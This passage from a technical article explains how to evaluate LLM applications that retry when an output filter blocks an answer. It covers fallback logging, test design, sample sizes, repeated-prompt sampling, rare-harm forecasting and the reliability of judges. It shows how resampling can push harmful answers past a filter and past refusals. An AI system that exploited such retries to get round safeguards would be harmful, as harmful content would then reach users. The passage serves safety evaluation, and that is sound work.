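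The name of the model matters because a different model may answer than the one the application requested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers of Fable 5 couldn't readily tell which model had answered. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 percent, so a score recorded under Fable's name would have measured Opus 4.8.

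Existing tools supply part of the record. Anthropic's responses list every attempt with its model and token counts. LiteLLM logs the model originally requested and the number of fallbacks. Anthropic's current documentation shows the policy area of the first refusal in a marker placed where the models switch, although UK AISI says Anthropic no longer reports it once a fallback model has answered. The marker is missing on later turns that go directly to the fallback model, so counting markers would understate how often that model answers. Anthropic advises developers to log each refusal and each fallback answer as separate events and set an alert on the gap between the two counts.

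A record of single attempts can still miss misuse that develops over a conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the conversation after each of its responses, noting the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7 percent of flagged conversations would be harmful, so reviewers need the urgency score to decide which to read first.

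A full log contains the harmful text that the filter kept from users, along with private conversations. Anthropic says it records all human access to the data it retains from its most capable models and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. A builder who stores blocked outputs needs similar limits on who can read them and how long they are kept.

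## Testing the whole loop

A safety test of the model estimates how often its first answers are harmful, and a test of the filter estimates what fraction of the harmful answers in a fixed collection it misses. Multiplying these two averages doesn't account for risky requests making up a larger share of later attempts, and neither test can detect a bug in the code that connects the model and filter. Suppose a bug in the 99-to-1 example makes the loop deliver its fifth draw even when the filter blocks it. About 360 of the 100,000 requests reach a fifth draw, and nearly all of those draws are harmful. The number of harmful answers delivered would therefore rise from 524 to about 880, with no change in the test scores of the model or the filter.

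### What to report

A builder needs at least four figures to compare a loop with the alternatives. The table gives them for the 99-to-1 example.

| | No check | Block-once | Up to 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered harm, per request | 2.88% | 0.29% | 0.52% |
| Harmful share of delivered answers | 2.88% | 0.31% | 0.53% |
| Requests left unanswered | 0% | 7.4% | 0.36% |
| Cost, in average draws per request | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

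The delivered-harm figure means little without the share of requests left unanswered, because an application that never answered would deliver no harm. Refusals of harmless requests also need a separate count, because they pass the filter and look like delivered answers. An average over all requests obscures how much more work risky requests take. The loop makes about 3.5 draws for a risky request and barely more than one for an ordinary request, and each draw adds a filter call and a delay.

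### Running the test

The builder first fixes a set of test requests before seeing any results. The set should contain ordinary requests from real traffic, harmful requests, and borderline ones that look dangerous but are harmless, such as the question about killing a frozen process. Each harmful request should appear in several wordings, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording can change the harm probability by orders of magnitude.

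The builder has to keep the results for each group separate until weighting them by that group's share of traffic. In the example with five attempts, a test with equal numbers of ordinary and risky requests would give delivered harm of 15.7 percent, while the weighted figure is 0.52 percent. If the share of risky requests is unknown, the builder can report the result for several plausible shares.

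The test then sends every request through the complete loop, with the same model version, settings, retry limit, added instructions and fallbacks that users will get. The software should save every draw and its attempt number.

The delivered answers are labeled by a judge that is independent of the filter. They have all passed the filter, so using it as the judge would find no harm. A judge that makes similar mistakes would also miss some of the harm that the filter missed. Suppose the filter and the judge each miss 10 percent of harmful answers. If their errors are unrelated, the judge catches 90 percent of the harmful answers delivered. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the average among the nine judges described earlier, it catches only 55 percent. A model from another developer, with differently worded instructions, is a reasonable first choice of judge, but the only way to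 find out whether it catches what the filter missed is to check answers by hand.

For that check, a person reads the answers the judge labelled harmful and a random sample of those it labelled harmless. The sample should include extra answers from later attempts.

### Counting harm by attempt

The loop's first attempt is the same as the block-once policy, so one run of the loop measures both. Harmful answers delivered on the first attempt would also have reached users under block-once, so retrying added only those delivered on later attempts.

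| Attempt | Harmful answers delivered | Harmless answers delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 92,264 |
| 2 | 87 | 6,253 |
| 3 | 61 | 477 |
| 4 | 49 | 79 |
| 5 | 40 | 44 |

The same run also gives the result for every smaller limit on attempts. A loop with two attempts would have delivered 375 harmful answers, so the last three attempts together added about 150 harmful answers and 600 harmless ones. A builder might well decide to keep the second attempt but drop the last three.

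The comparison works only if the first attempt uses the same settings as block-once. It still works when refusals trigger retries, because block-once would have delivered the refusal. It doesn't work for a design that draws several answers and picks the best, since the user may not get the answer block-once would have delivered.

A test on a fixed list of requests also leaves out how people react. Under block-once, more users see the fixed message, and some of them will send the request again. The test doesn't include these repeat requests, so it may overstate how much harm the automatic retries add. A trial with real users could avoid this by counting harmful answers per user instead of per request.

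### How many requests the test needs

Comparing two separate groups of requests, one for block-once and one for the loop, takes a much larger test than most builders would expect. The usual aim is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (its significance level). If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, each group then needs about

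n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests. For delivered harm of 0.29 and 0.52 percent (0.288 and 0.524 before rounding), that is about 11,400 requests in each group.

With the attempt numbers, a run of about 1,270 requests has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer on a later attempt. One such answer, confirmed by hand, is enough to show that retrying can add harm. Estimating how much harm it adds, to within a quarter of the true value, takes about 61 such answers, or roughly 26,000 requests from the mixed traffic.

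Testing the risky requests on their own helps even more. Their delivered harm is 9 percent under block-once and 31 percent with five attempts, a difference that about 50 requests per group would usually reveal. For ordinary requests, the formula gives about 1.6 million per group. It makes sense to test for added harm mostly with harmful requests and to use the ordinary and borderline ones mainly to measure unanswered requests and cost.

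A small test that finds no harm is weak evidence of safety. If each request has probability p of ending in a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about 1 percent, 300 requests have a 5 percent chance of producing no harmful answers, so a clean result can't rule out lower rates with 95 percent confidence. The five-attempt loop in the example would have a 21 percent chance of producing no harmful answers in 300 requests. Ruling out rates above 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 requests without a harmful answer.

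### Repeating the same request

With a fixed number of runs, a tester can either try more prompts or repeat each prompt more times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeated each prompt more times, an approach engineers use to find out how often a component fails under stress. The study used about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety test set organised by risk categories from regulations and policies, to compare GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B.

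A shallow test collected three answers per prompt at temperature 0. A deep test collected 100 answers at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers.

In the shallow test, Gemma and GPT-OSS looked almost equally safe, with scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt at the same temperature, 19.5 percent of Gemma's answers and 7.8 percent of GPT-OSS's counted as failures. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing had hidden the difference.

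The number of answers can't explain the gap by itself, because three answers per prompt estimate the same average failure rate as 100, only with more noise. The scoring gave 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for one that didn't explicitly refuse, and 0 for a harmful or garbled one. On that scale, the labels from the 100-answer test would give Gemma a score of about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. Something else presumably differed between the two tests, such as how the scores were combined.

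Broadwater and Broadwater later ran a larger test that separates the two effects. They sent 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts to two of the models, five times each in one run and 150 times each in another.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failing answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 answers each | 771 | 84 |
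| Prompts with a failure, 150 answers each | 1,554 | 290 |

The extra answers left the average failure rate almost unchanged but revealed two to three times as many prompts that could fail. Testing more requests once each is therefore better for estimating how much harm reaches users across traffic, while repeated runs are better for finding which requests are dangerous.

Gemma's failure rate was also about thirty times lower than in the earlier study, although both studies used AIR-BENCH prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The prompts selected and the temperature differed, but these differences may not explain so large a gap. Relying on a published failure rate instead of testing the actual application would be unwise.

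The results also depend on the definition of failure. If only harmful answers count, Broadwater's failure rates are 5.4 percent for Gemma and 1.3 percent for GPT-OSS. Also counting answers that never explicitly refuse raises them to 19.5 and 1.7 percent, and adding garbled text raises GPT-OSS's to 7.8 percent. Gemma's failure rate is therefore about 4, 11 or 2.5 times GPT-OSS's. In a test of a retry loop, garbled text should count as an unusable answer, not as delivered harm.

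Broadwater found that estimates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* reports the same range for about 225 prompts, but it has the same author, method and models, so it adds little independent support. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of three raised the estimated cost of testing 225 prompts from $0.06 to $0.95 per model. Fifty answers are enough for a stable average but too few to reliably find rare failures. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 times on average, a set of 50 answers will contain none about 95 percent of the time.

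Testers can choose which prompts to repeat. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the five-answer results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. Testing the 10 percent it ranked highest found 25 percent of Qwen's hidden failures. Testing the prompts closest in meaning to ones that had already failed found 24 percent, and a builder could do that without training a model.

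Larsen recommends sampling at least three answers per prompt, because the most common verdict among three matched the 20-answer majority for 95 percent of prompts, compared with 92.5 percent for a single answer. But a majority verdict can mislead someone testing a retry loop. If a model refuses a request in 14 of 20 answers and complies in 6, the majority verdict is refusal, but a loop that retries refusals would get a compliant answer within three attempts about 66 percent of the time.

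### Forecasting harms too rare to observe

Some harms are serious enough that one case in 100,000 requests matters, but few builders can run a test large enough to catch it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be.

For each query, they estimate the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, then look at how the highest p grows with the number of queries. In their data, −log of this highest p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

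Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has p = 0.1 percent and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 1 percent. With natural logarithms, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 3.1 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, which means p = 4.6 percent. For the riskiest of 100,000, p will be 13 percent. The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test instead of using two points.

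Jones and colleagues tried this on queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This accuracy is too low to choose between two similar loops, but it is enough to distinguish a risk of one in 100 from one in a million.

Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave accurate forecasts. The method depends heavily on which ten queries happen to be riskiest. It also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, which would not hold if attackers changed their wording after each failure.

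The study didn't include retry loops. A builder could apply the method by running the whole loop many times on each query and setting p to the share of runs that return a harmful output. Rare harms would take many more runs to measure. Angell and colleagues' sampling method can estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's internals and covers only single draws.

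### When the judge is wrong

Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1 percent of the 35,005 answers they both labelled, but the first found compliance in 5.6 percent of the answers and the second in 8.3 percent. Switching from the first judge to the second would raise the measured compliance rate by about half, with no change in the model.

Agreement looks high partly because most answers are refusals, which both judges usually label correctly. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

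κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping its own label proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table also includes the two automated measures that Broadwater and Broadwater applied to Qwen's answers. The table's chance figures follow from the published counts.

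| | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen's two judges | 89.1% | 71.2% | 0.62 |
| Broadwater and Broadwater, no safety prompt | 95.8% | 88.6% | 0.634 |
| Broadwater and Broadwater, safety prompt | 98.85% | 98.1% | 0.387 |

The two measures agreed most often with the safety prompt, where kappa was lowest. So few answers were harmful with that prompt that the measures would have agreed 98.1 percent of the time by chance. A judge that labelled every answer harmless would have agreed with the binary measure 99.4 percent of the time, more often than the StrongREJECT measure did.

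Kappa falls when harmful answers are rare, so a low kappa doesn't prove that the judges are poor. Suppose two judges each catch 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. If 10 percent of answers are harmful, their kappa is 0.80. If 0.5 percent are harmful, it falls to 0.28, although the judges are just as accurate. At that rate, more than two thirds of the answers that either judge flags are harmless.

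The same judge would badly distort the 99-to-1 example. It would flag about 1,180 answers under block-once, where 288 are harmful, and about 1,460 with five attempts, where 524 are harmful. The loop would appear to increase harmful answers by 24 percent over block-once, when the true increase is 82 percent. The count by attempt would be more accurate, because most harmless answers, and so most false alarms, occur on the first attempt. The judge would flag about 281 answers on later attempts, compared with 236 that are actually harmful.

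The same judge can also give identical answers different labels. When Larsen compared pairs of word-for-word identical answers from Qwen 2.5, this happened in 3.6 percent of them. The judge ran at its default temperature, so lowering it, where the provider allows that, might reduce the problem.

Reading the flagged answers by hand removes false alarms but doesn't find the harmful answers the judge missed. In the 200-answer check by Broadwater and Broadwater, the human reader found 96 failures, and the reported figures imply that the judge missed 23 of them. Broadwater recommends checking extra answers near the boundary between a safe answer and a failure to refuse. In the 99-to-1 example, one person could also read every answer the loop accepts on the third attempt or later, because there are only about 750.
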